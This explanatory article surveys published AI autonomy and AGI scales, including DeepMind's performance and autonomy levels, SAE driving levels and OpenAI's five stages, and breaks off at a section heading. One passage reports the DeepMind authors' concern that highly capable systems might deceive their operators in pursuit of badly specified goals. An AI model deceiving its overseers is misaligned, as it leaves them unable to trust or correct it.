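# Published autonomy scales for AI agents and general AI systems

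## What an autonomy scale grades

An autonomy scale is a numbered list of levels that describes how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on its own. Laboratories, academic researchers, software developers and vendors have published many of these scales since 2023. Some related scales describe how close a system comes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Most of the scales run from tools that act only when instructed to systems that need no human involvement. They do not all grade the same property, so a system can correctly be placed at level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another.

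Suppose a software developer uses a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads source code, edits files and runs tests. In the afternoon, she has it show her every change and wait for her approval. In the evening, she changes a setting so that it no longer waits, and leaves it a list of forty bugs to fix overnight. The agent edits, tests, discards what fails and moves on to the next bug without stopping for anyone. She changed only the agent's autonomy, since the model, the tools and the code it was given are the same as in the afternoon.

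In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the general argument that an agent's autonomy is a decision its developer makes, not an automatic result of using a better model. They follow one imaginary agent through five levels, changing only how it interacts with the user and keeping its model, tools, computer and the user's request the same. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can work alone on a simple, well-scoped job. Feng and colleagues grant that capability may influence the developer's decision. Few people would leave a poor agent to fix forty bugs overnight without supervision.

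### The basic terms

Feng and colleagues define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. For the coding agent, the environment is a code repository and a command line. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, presents two narrower definitions from companies. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on language models directing their own processes and tool use. Both require some independence. A program that asks for approval before every edit might not qualify under OpenAI's definition, but under Feng and colleagues' definition it is an agent with little autonomy, so a scale that includes low levels of autonomy needs the broader definition.

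Autonomy is how far a system operates without its user's involvement. Feng and colleagues define it as how far the developer designed the system to do so, and they define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. When a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot becomes the specialist's user. An agent that refers every step to another program acting as its user therefore has low autonomy on their definition, even if no human is supervising it.

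Agency is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Feng and colleagues use "intention" loosely to mean any impetus to act, so the definition covers software as well as people. A system's agency depends partly on its tools and access, and they use two examples to distinguish it from autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs continuously in the background and processes many sums without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent that has many tools but repeatedly stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer worried about the agent with many tools would give it fewer, whereas one worried about the calculator agent would supervise it more.

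This usage is far from universal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes agency as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance, and make it one of five dimensions of "agenticness", which is how far a system has the characteristics people associate with agents. Whether autonomy is treated as a capacity or a design choice affects a system's grade. If it is a capacity, the coding agent had as much of it in the afternoon, when the developer held it back, as it had at midnight.

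Three more terms describe what a system can do rather than how much supervision it needs. Capability is what it can do in tests, regardless of what its owner allows it to do in use. Performance is how well it does a task, usually compared with a stated group of people, such as professional programmers. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a stated level of performance. A chess program plays better than any human but can do nothing else, which is why Google DeepMind's matrix of AGI levels puts performance and generality on separate axes.

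Loose terms cause problems for people who use agents. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to issue a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

### Two older models

Graded scales of automation are decades older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how human operators and computers could jointly control remote underwater vehicles, and proposed ten levels of automation. According to Sheridan's later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but the 1978 report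 had not set out to give any. Later authors adopted the idea of intermediate levels, along with a correction from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). That paper divided a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed one system a different level for each. A coding agent might read the whole repository without asking but still need approval to change a line, and a single autonomy level would not show that difference.

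The other model comes from road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited by its number, *J3016*, has six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. A level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature handles both, while the driver supervises. From level 3 the system does all the driving within stated conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the system also deals with its own failures, such as by pulling onto the shoulder. At level 5 it is no longer limited to stated conditions and can drive wherever a typically skilled driver could. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* recommends adapting this scale to AI agents in general, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) does so: its level 0 is equivalent to hard-coding a task,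 its level 3 agent decides when to hand control back to a person, and its level 5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions. *J3016* can define "all conditions" by what a skilled driver could handle because driving is one task, but there is no such standard for an agent that may do both accounting and programming.

### What the numbers permit

Most autonomy scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels are ranked but the steps between them need not be equal in size. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since second place beats third whatever the gap. An ordinal scale lets a reader rank one system above another, identify the highest in a group, or set a threshold, such as requiring a manager's signature for anything above level 3. It does not justify subtracting one level from another, calling level 4 "twice" level 2, or taking an average.

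Averaging SAE levels can mislead because the steps between them represent different kinds of change. Going from level 1 to level 2 means the system controls both steering and speed instead of just one of them. Going from level 4 to level 5 removes every designed restriction on place, weather and time of day, yet it also counts as one step. A fleet with half its cars at level 1 and half at level 5 has an average of 3, but none of its cars works as level 3 describes, with the system handing over to a person who has not been supervising it.

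People still average such ratings, though they sometimes notice the problems this causes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) helps companies sort their own agents into three risk tiers. The user rates an agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the authority to execute transactions, and the framework averages the ratings for the dimensions that apply. An agent with eleven ratings of 1 and a single 3, for full authority over transactions, would average 14/12, or about 1.17, well below the framework's low-risk cutoff of 1.5.

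Liu and colleagues anticipated this and added a rule that any rating of 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. This rule makes the average redundant. An agent rated 1 throughout averages exactly 1 and goes in the low tier, an agent whose highest rating is 2 goes in the medium tier whatever its average, and an agent with any 3 goes in the highest tier. The tier therefore depends only on the highest rating and a separate check on the agent's autonomy level. Taking the highest rating is valid for ordinal ratings because it uses only their order. The autonomy check also uses only order, grouping the five levels of Feng and colleagues into low risk (levels 1 and 2), medium risk (3 and 4) and high risk (5).

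SAE International's *J3016* describes its levels of driving automation as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements and imply no ranking in merit or technical sophistication. The levels can still be ordered by how much of the driving the machine does, but that order is a poor guide to how hard a system is to build. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at level 4 for decades, because nothing unexpected can get onto the track. A level 3 system for open roads, with mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. The level mostly records who does what, so a full description also needs the conditions under which the arrangement holds. Similarly, an AI agent that runs unattended in a sealed test environment has a high level of autonomy but may be technically very simple.

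*J3016* also rules out fractional levels. When "Level 2-Plus" came up, one of the people behind the standard told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, "There are no in-betweens!" The levels are meant to establish who must act when something goes wrong, and rating a car at level 2.5 would leave that unclear.

### Five things a scale may grade

A vehicle's manufacturer assigns its SAE level, and nobody measures it. *J3016* states that no complete set of tests could verify a level, and that the level reflects what the manufacturer intended. A level 5 car that meets a road it cannot handle is not automatically reclassified as level 4. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer level 2 on the highway and level 4 in a car park, just as the coding agent has one mode for the afternoon and another for the night.

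Scales for AI systems are less uniform in what their levels measure. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reviews earlier approaches, some of which grade the length of the tasks a system can complete, some the degree of human oversight, and some an agent's freedom to choose its own outputs and actions. If the scales that companies write for their own use are included, a published level may describe any of five things.

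| What the scale grades | What would settle the level | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system's ability | Tests of what it can do unaided | The same level by day and by night |
| The system's design | Its code and settings | The model picks the next step at both hours; the approval step exists only by day |
| The user's role | The part that the design leaves to the user | She approves each change by day and has no part at night |
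| The permission the system holds | The rules of the organization that runs it | Her employer might allow night runs on test code and forbid them on payment code |
| The organization that uses it | Evidence of how far its staff have adopted the technology | The level belongs to her employer, whichever agent it buys |

Claims about an agent's ability, permission and design call for different evidence. If a laboratory reports that its agent completes tasks that would take a person a day, another laboratory can repeat the test and get a worse result. Permission doesn't depend on test results. If an employer forbids unattended changes to payment code, the agent's permitted autonomy there is low however well it would have done, and switching to a better model doesn't change the rule. Design can be assessed from the software itself, so *Measuring AI agent autonomy* proposes rating agents by inspecting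 their code and tries the method on a selection of applications. The code can show whether the developer fixed the order of steps in advance, which is called a workflow, or let the model choose them.

Of the things these scales grade, the user's role is the hardest to distinguish from the others. Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a matter of design but define their levels by what the user does, from operator at the bottom to observer at the top. Their scale therefore does not separate the intended role from the user's actual behaviour, although the two can differ in use. SAE International defines "role" as what a design expects of a person, whatever that person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. The developer with the coding agent could spend her afternoon approving changes she has not read. By design she would still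 be supervising every edit, but the code would be no better checked than the code the agent wrote overnight.

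## Google DeepMind's levels of performance, generality and autonomy

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a paper proposing a framework with separate tables for a system's ability and its user's role. In the conference version, *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) rate a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. They then describe six ways a person and an AI system can share a task, which they call levels of autonomy. They connect the two tables by predicting how capable a system must be before people can successfully use it in each of these ways.

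In the original version, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023) hoped the levels would give people a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress towards AGI, as the SAE levels of driving automation had done for cars. Unlike an SAE level, a performance level is a claim about what a system can do, so a test could prove it wrong. The autonomy levels are closer to SAE's because they describe the user's part in the work.

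### The six principles

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions and tests of AGI, from the Turing test of 1950 to a 2023 argument that chatbots already qualified. They considered the strengths and weaknesses of each and drew up six principles for a good definition:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, whatever the process behind it. This rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", in which a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, because scientists do not agree on how to test a machine for consciousness.
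2. It should cover performance as well as generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that leading chatbots were already AGI because they could handle so many subjects and tasks. Morris and colleagues object that a chatbot with unreliable code or mathematics does not perform well enough for its breadth to settle the matter.
3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and recognizing when to ask a person for help. A system could therefore be an AGI without being able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is one of five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed.
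4. It should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. If AGI meant having replaced a certain share of workers, a licensing law could stop a system from qualifying without changing its abilities at all.
5. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, a property known as ecological validity. Such tasks may be harder to score automatically than conventional benchmarks.
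6. It should set out stages on the way to AGI as well as the destination.

The levels come from the second and sixth principles. Performance and generality became the two axes of a matrix, and the stages became its rows. The third principle also affected the matrix, which counts a system as general only if it can do metacognitive tasks. The remaining principles mostly concern testing. Under the fourth, for example, a laboratory could reach a level with a system it never released.

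### Performance and generality

The matrix has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Morris and colleagues describe their placement of example systems in the matrix as approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
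|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson | Not yet achieved |
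| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the people it is compared with. From level 2 upward, those people are adults who have the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 instead compares the system with an unskilled person.

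The gap between levels 1 and 2 therefore varies by task. Someone who has never studied Latin can translate almost none of it. A program that translates half the sentences correctly is far better than that person but may still be worse than most people who read Latin. The gap is much smaller for a task that nearly every adult has mastered, such as recognizing a cat in a photograph.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. For example, a system that matched the best 1% of skilled adults on 40 out of 100 tasks, but did no better than an unskilled person on the other 60, would be rated only Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", and they do not propose a benchmark.

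Under this rule, the leading chatbots of September 2023, including ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, were Emerging AGI overall. They were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depended on getting facts right. The same models also appear in the narrow column at level 2, for the tasks they did well. Google's Gemini, announced in December 2023, was added to the Emerging AGI cell later.

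Because one overall level hides this unevenness, Morris and colleagues recommend that developers report a model's mix of performance levels in its model card, the document that describes its abilities and limits. They warn that a model that acquired strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Its overall level would not show which it had learned first.

The rating of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 shows how rough the ratings are. Morris and colleagues estimate that it is at the Expert level (level 3) because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But their rule requires comparing it with people who can draw, and beating 90% of them is much harder than beating most of the public. They keep it below level 4 because it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers or produces illegible text.

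"Levels of AGI" adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most people cannot write prompts that get the best from it. As evidence, the paper cites user studies and online marketplaces where skilled users sell prompts. It says tests should approximate the performance that people get in actual use. This is hard to reconcile with its fourth principle, which focuses on potential, since DALL-E 2 has the potential to work at the Expert level. A tester who wrote expert prompts could therefore rate the same system a level higher than one who recruited ordinary users.

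Level 5, the top of the general column, means doing a wide range of tasks better than any human. Morris and colleagues think such a system could also have abilities that people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Any success at a task no human can do would count as outperforming everyone, so they expect superhuman systems to handle a broader range of tasks than systems at lower levels.

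The levels also help explain why people disagree about whether AGI already exists. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI. They match several others most closely to Competent AGI, including one from Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, who described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues consider closer to Exceptional AGI. Two people could agree about what a chatbot can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because one is using a level 1 definition and the other a level 4 definition.

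### Six levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues define autonomy by how a person and an AI system interact. They say older scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's, instead grade how much control a designer gives up to the computer. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the coding agent that fixed bugs all night with nobody involved would be at or near level 5, regardless of the quality of its fixes.

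| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Capability that "unlocks" it | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | None needed | None beyond existing ones |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts of it | Using a search engine, checking grammar, translating a sign | Possible: Emerging Narrow. Likely: Competent Narrow | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
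| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Summarizing documents, generating code | Possible: Competent Narrow. Likely: Expert Narrow or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI are equal partners and coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess by playing and analysing games with an AI | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
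| 4: Expert | The AI leads, while the person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery, as in protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow. Likely: Expert AGI | Widespread loss of purpose, mass job losses, a decline in humans' sense of being exceptional |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants, marked "not yet unlocked" | Likely: Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

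Morris and colleagues use "unlocking" to mean that, at a certain capability, people can possibly, or will likely, deploy a kind of interaction successfully and adopt it. A developer can still give a weak system more autonomy than it can handle. The table's entries are predictions about when each kind of interaction would work, and the paper offers no experiments to support them.

Morris and colleagues say that capability makes forms of interaction possible but does not determine which one people choose. Other researchers partly dispute this claim. Morris and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive itself anywhere. Its driving system would be at level 4 or 5 in the narrow column, but people would still have reasons to drive a car with no automation. Learners need to practise, examiners need to see what learners can do, some people enjoy driving, and bad weather might make the sensors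 unreliable.

The higher autonomy levels also have requirements that a single performance level does not capture. To work well, Collaborators, Experts and Agents may need strong metacognitive and social abilities, such as recognizing when to ask for help and understanding what another person knows. The definition of an Agent also assumes that the system will act as people intend without continuous oversight and will still know when to consult them. A system that did excellent work on every task it attempted could still be a poor Agent if it never asked for help.

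The Consultant role becomes likely at level 3 (Expert) for narrow systems but at level 1 (Emerging) for general ones. Morris and colleagues attribute this difference to the uneven abilities of general systems. A general system at level 1 may reach level 2, or perhaps level 3, on some tasks, and people can use it as a Consultant for those.

Suppose a programmer wants help writing functions. A narrow code generator does only this task, so its level describes the help she will get. If it is Competent, half of skilled programmers could do as well or better, and she may not bother to use it. An Expert one outperforms nine in ten of them, so she has much more reason to use it. A general chatbot's overall level is a poor guide to its coding. It could be rated Emerging because it is bad at mathematics and gets facts wrong, weaknesses she can avoid by using it only for code.

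This explains why an Emerging AGI could be a useful Consultant, but only partly why that outcome is "likely". Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at simple coding, and a narrow system at that level makes the Consultant role only "possible". For a general system to meet the narrow standard for "likely", some of its abilities would have to reach Expert, and Morris and colleagues say only that this may "perhaps" happen. A chatbot's wide range of abilities might itself make people more willing to adopt it, since they need to learn only one tool, but that argument is not in the paper.

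Both tables also use the name "Expert", for level 3 of performance and level 4 of autonomy. An Expert AGI performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, whereas "AI as an Expert" leads a task while a person helps. Expert performance makes Expert autonomy likely, but someone could use an Expert AGI as a simple Tool.

Performance and autonomy each affect risk. Morris and colleagues expect that below Expert AGI most risks will come from what people do, including deliberate and accidental misuse. Expert AGI should make fewer mistakes than a weaker system, but it could replace workers across many industries. They think the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and ASI, where a system might deceive the people operating it in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The autonomy table adds risks that depend on how a system is used. A recommender system that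 chooses most of a person's entertainment is only a Consultant, but it could contribute to radicalization.

The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that an AGI benchmark include items based on the AI Safety Levels of Anthropic, another AI developer, which match dangerous capabilities with the precautions a developer should take. A system's performance level would then point to specific risks and safeguards. The researchers lean towards testing in a sealed environment for dangerous abilities such as deception, but acknowledge that malicious developers could use a public test to improve those abilities.

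### The 2025 revision and use of the levels

Morris and colleagues presented the framework as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They revised it in September 2025, renaming level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which they thought described it better. The revision kept the 2024 example systems and the September 2023 assessment of frontier models, so that assessment is two years older than the date on the first page.

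Shah, Irpan and colleagues had already used the new name, Exceptional AGI, in April 2025 to set the scope of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The term refers to systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan covers chatbots, agents and some kinds of AI that help to improve AI, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later research.

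Shah and colleagues chose level 4 even though they see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human ability. They assume that ability will grow without large, sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase gradually, so researchers can prepare for the next few advances and leave more powerful systems until later. Morris and colleagues also expect extreme risks to become more likely and full autonomy to become practical at level 4, so a plan that stopped at level 3 would have missed much of what it was meant to prevent.

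Later DeepMind work still uses the levels as a reference point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) calls them a first step. The paper proposes testing ten mental faculties, but it profiles only hypothetical systems. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg helped write the levels framework and also worked on this proposal and the safety plan, so DeepMind's use of the levels is weak evidence that people who did not help write them find them useful.

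Researchers elsewhere have adapted the framework. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the matrix and marks a proposed path on it from Emerging AGI to Expert AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) adopts the six principles but replaces the levels with three of its own. The first, "Embryonic AGI", covered the best systems of the time. A system at the third level must be able to keep developing itself towards a goal without human intervention. This makes independence from people part of the definition of AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues keep it in a separate table.

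In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares DeepMind's levels with rival approaches, including one that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. He concludes that the approaches measure different quantities. Better evidence about a system's performance would not settle an argument with someone who thinks learning efficiency is what matters. Aguilera Briones also asks who should have the authority to set the definition and certify that a system meets it, because the answer affects company valuations and regulation. DeepMind has an interest in the result because it wrote these levels and builds systems they classify.

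The same article reports that frontier models are at the Emerging AGI level and that no public system is at Competent AGI. These ratings repeat the framework's own and are not a new assessment of the models available in 2026. Aguilera Briones based the comparison on sources from 2024 and 2025.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by DeepMind researchers on what might follow AGI, comes closer to giving current models a new rating. It defines AGI as Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, and says that current models are already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". This implies that no current model has reached level 2 in the general column. The report makes this judgement only briefly, without listing the tasks on which current models fall short or giving test results for those tasks.

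Genewein and colleagues also describe the threshold more loosely than the original matrix does. They equate Competent AGI with median human performance on most cognitive tasks, while the matrix requires median performance among adults who have the relevant skill. The typical adult cannot write a computer program, so a system that programs poorly could meet the first standard and fail the second. A model could therefore qualify as AGI under the 2026 report's definition before it qualified as Competent AGI on the 2023 matrix.

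The report defines ASI more strictly than the matrix does. On the matrix, ASI has to outperform every individual human, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups of experts across virtually all areas of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and expect ASI to do better in a tenth of the time or less. The report also calls AlphaGo superhuman at Go, while the matrix puts it one level lower, at Exceptional.

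The autonomy table has also become harder to apply. Its 2025 version still marks autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and has no entry for an Agent below Exceptional AGI. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which an OpenAI system autonomously found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Morris and colleagues said that a general system's strengths might unlock higher autonomy for particular tasks, but the table has no place to record a system that can work alone on security flaws and still needs supervision on other tasks.

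## OpenAI's five stages from chatbots to organizations

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's five-stage scale comes from one news report. OpenAI presented the scale to employees at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it on 11 July, according to the news site PYMNTS. The stages, which OpenAI also calls levels, run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Unlike Google DeepMind's matrix, which measures performance against people in every row, OpenAI's scale measures something different at each stage.

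### What OpenAI has disclosed

Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI* reprints Bloomberg's report, which relied mainly on an OpenAI spokesperson. OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders drew up the stages and considered them a work in progress. They planned to share the stages with investors and others outside the company, collect feedback from employees, investors and the board, and might then revise the stages.

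In a brief post on X on 23 July, OpenAI said it was working on levels to help it and its stakeholders "categorize and track AI progress" and promised to share more soon, according to 311 Institute's *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running companies*. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* took the post as official confirmation of the leaked stages. It suggested that OpenAI might have been responding to the senators' letter, since the company posted about several safety matters at the same time.

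OpenAI appears never to have published a fuller definition. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, listed the stages at a developer event that October, but gave only their names and added the word "roughly".

The stages exist in two versions. Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document with a short phrase for each stage, and Bloomberg's own article described some stages in more detail. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats the short phrases.

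| Stage | Wording in OpenAI's document | Description in Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools |
| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
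| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5: Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

The longer descriptions are often harder to satisfy. The coding agent that fixes forty bugs overnight can take actions, but it works for one night rather than the several days the longer description requires. At stage 4, a program that helps a chemist search for a new compound aids in invention even if the chemist is the inventor, but the longer description requires the system itself to come up with the innovation. Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, an account of a talk by Altman, is more demanding still, describing Innovators as capable of new scientific discoveries.

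At the July meeting, executives told employees that OpenAI was at stage 1 but "on the cusp" of stage 2. They also demonstrated a research project that used GPT-4. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills close to human reasoning. Less than three months later, Altman said that a new model, o1, had clearly reached stage 2.

### What changes at each step

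A program qualifies for Stage 1 if people can talk to it in ordinary language, whether or not its answers are good. 311 Institute notes that chatbots of the time often made up information and presented it with full confidence.

Stage 2 adds reasoning, but the two versions set different standards for it. "Human-level" could mean the level of an ordinary adult, while Bloomberg's description refers to someone with a doctorate. That description covers only "basic" tasks, on which a doctorate may make little difference. It also denies tools to the person but leaves open whether the system may use them, so a model that can run code might qualify by outscoring a person who has no calculator.

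People judged o1 differently depending on the standard they used. The commentary video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024) compared the model with an educated adult. It argued that it had become easier to devise a reasoning problem that o1 would pass and the adult would fail than the reverse. Yet an early version, o1-preview, scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a benchmark in which models write code to solve scientific research problems. SciCode has 80 main problems, split into 338 smaller ones whose solutions a model must combine. The video considered SciCode a better test for stage 4 than for stage 2. Someone who took the doctorate standard seriously could reasonably disagree, since people with doctorates are trained to solve research problems.

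Stage 3 adds duration, but neither version specifies how difficult the actions must be or how often they must succeed. "Several days" is also ambiguous. It could mean elapsed time or the amount of work a person would do in several days. An agent might do three days of a bookkeeper's work in an hour, or spend three days waiting for replies to emails. Olivier Toubia, a Columbia Business School professor quoted by 311 Institute, understood an Agent as something that could stand in for an employee on holiday for a few days.

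A system that works for days on a user's behalf presumably has considerable autonomy, but the user still sets the goal. Axios points out that none of OpenAI's stages mentions AI acting on its own initiative. The stages also do not specify how often an Agent may ask for help, so one that checked with its user every morning might still qualify.

Stage 4 adds the requirement that a system produce something new, and it has no duration requirement. A useful invention might take a month of experiments or a minute's thought. Neither version sets a minimum for originality or importance, so a better bottle opener and a new class of antibiotic could both count.

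Stage 5 concerns the scale of the work. An organization divides a large job among many people, coordinates them and keeps going when one of them leaves, and an AI system doing its work would have to do the equivalent. OpenAI has not indicated whether it means an organization like a neighbourhood taxi firm or one like an aircraft manufacturer. It also has not indicated whether the system must do all of the organization's work or only the part done at a computer.

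At the October event, Altman said that a system materially better than all of OpenAI at AI research would be a good milestone. The maker of the commentary video pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, classed fully autonomous AI research as a critical risk at the time. The five stages, at least as published, include no safeguards, so OpenAI could count the same system as progress under the stages and a critical risk under the framework.

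Toubia thought that every stage except reasoning had more to do with business uses than with science. The stages do resemble a list of increasingly valuable products: something to talk to, something to consult, a temporary worker, an inventor and a company. But this commercial order does not mean a system has to acquire the abilities in the same order.

### Whether the stages must come in order

An AI system can fit the description of stage 4, aiding invention, without fitting those of the earlier stages, although the numbering suggests that each stage includes the ones before it. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, aids invention by helping researchers design drugs, but it cannot hold a conversation, which stage 1 requires.

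Chatbots are a more relevant counterexample, because OpenAI had them in mind when it wrote the scale. In July 2024 Toubia said that, with a bit of guidance, ChatGPT could come up with ideas for a new app and create the code and promotional materials. He concluded that Innovators had, in some ways, already arrived. But at the time ChatGPT could not work for several days on a user's behalf, and OpenAI did not consider its technology to have reached stage 2.

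The commentary video describes a stronger case from a few months later. A mathematics professor reported that o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 family, thought for 43 seconds and produced a new and correct proof, which he found more elegant than the human one. This is a single anecdote, and a neater proof may not count as an invention. Still, if a model can produce something new in under a minute, doing so does not require the ability to act for days.

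An AI system could also reach the other stages out of order. Plenty of people who could not solve doctorate-level problems can book travel, chase invoices and run an office for a week, so an AI system might do the same and reach stage 3 without stage 2. Many grocery shops, taxi companies and factories neither employ anyone with a doctorate nor invent anything. A system that ran one of them could meet the description of stage 5 without meeting those of stages 2 and 4.

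The order is easier to defend if it describes which abilities help to build others. According to Maginative, Altman expected stage 2 to be a springboard to stage 3. Long tasks give a system many chances to go wrong. Suppose a job takes 500 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would complete fewer than 1% of such jobs. At 99.99%, it would complete about 95%. Better reasoning could make mistakes rarer and help the agent notice and repair those it did make, so good Reasoners would plausibly come before reliable Agents.

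The same argument is weaker for the later steps. Persistence helps with inventions that need long experiments, but not with a proof that takes 43 seconds. Inventiveness would help a system more in running a research laboratory than in running a car park. At most, the order is a forecast of how OpenAI's general-purpose models will develop, and a system that did not follow that order would show that the forecast was wrong.

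OpenAI placed itself at stage 1. Toubia's example would have put ChatGPT at stage 4 if a system's stage were the highest description it met and "aid in invention" had its ordinary meaning. OpenAI must therefore have either required a system to pass the earlier stages first or meant something more demanding by "invention", but it has published nothing that shows which.

Some readers took the order of the stages as a statement of what OpenAI intended to build. *OpenAI's Intelligence Levels*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged that the scale was not an explicit road map. But its author was concerned that OpenAI saw agents as a potential next step, when it could have continued to make AI that people use as a tool.

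### Whether the upper stages go beyond human level

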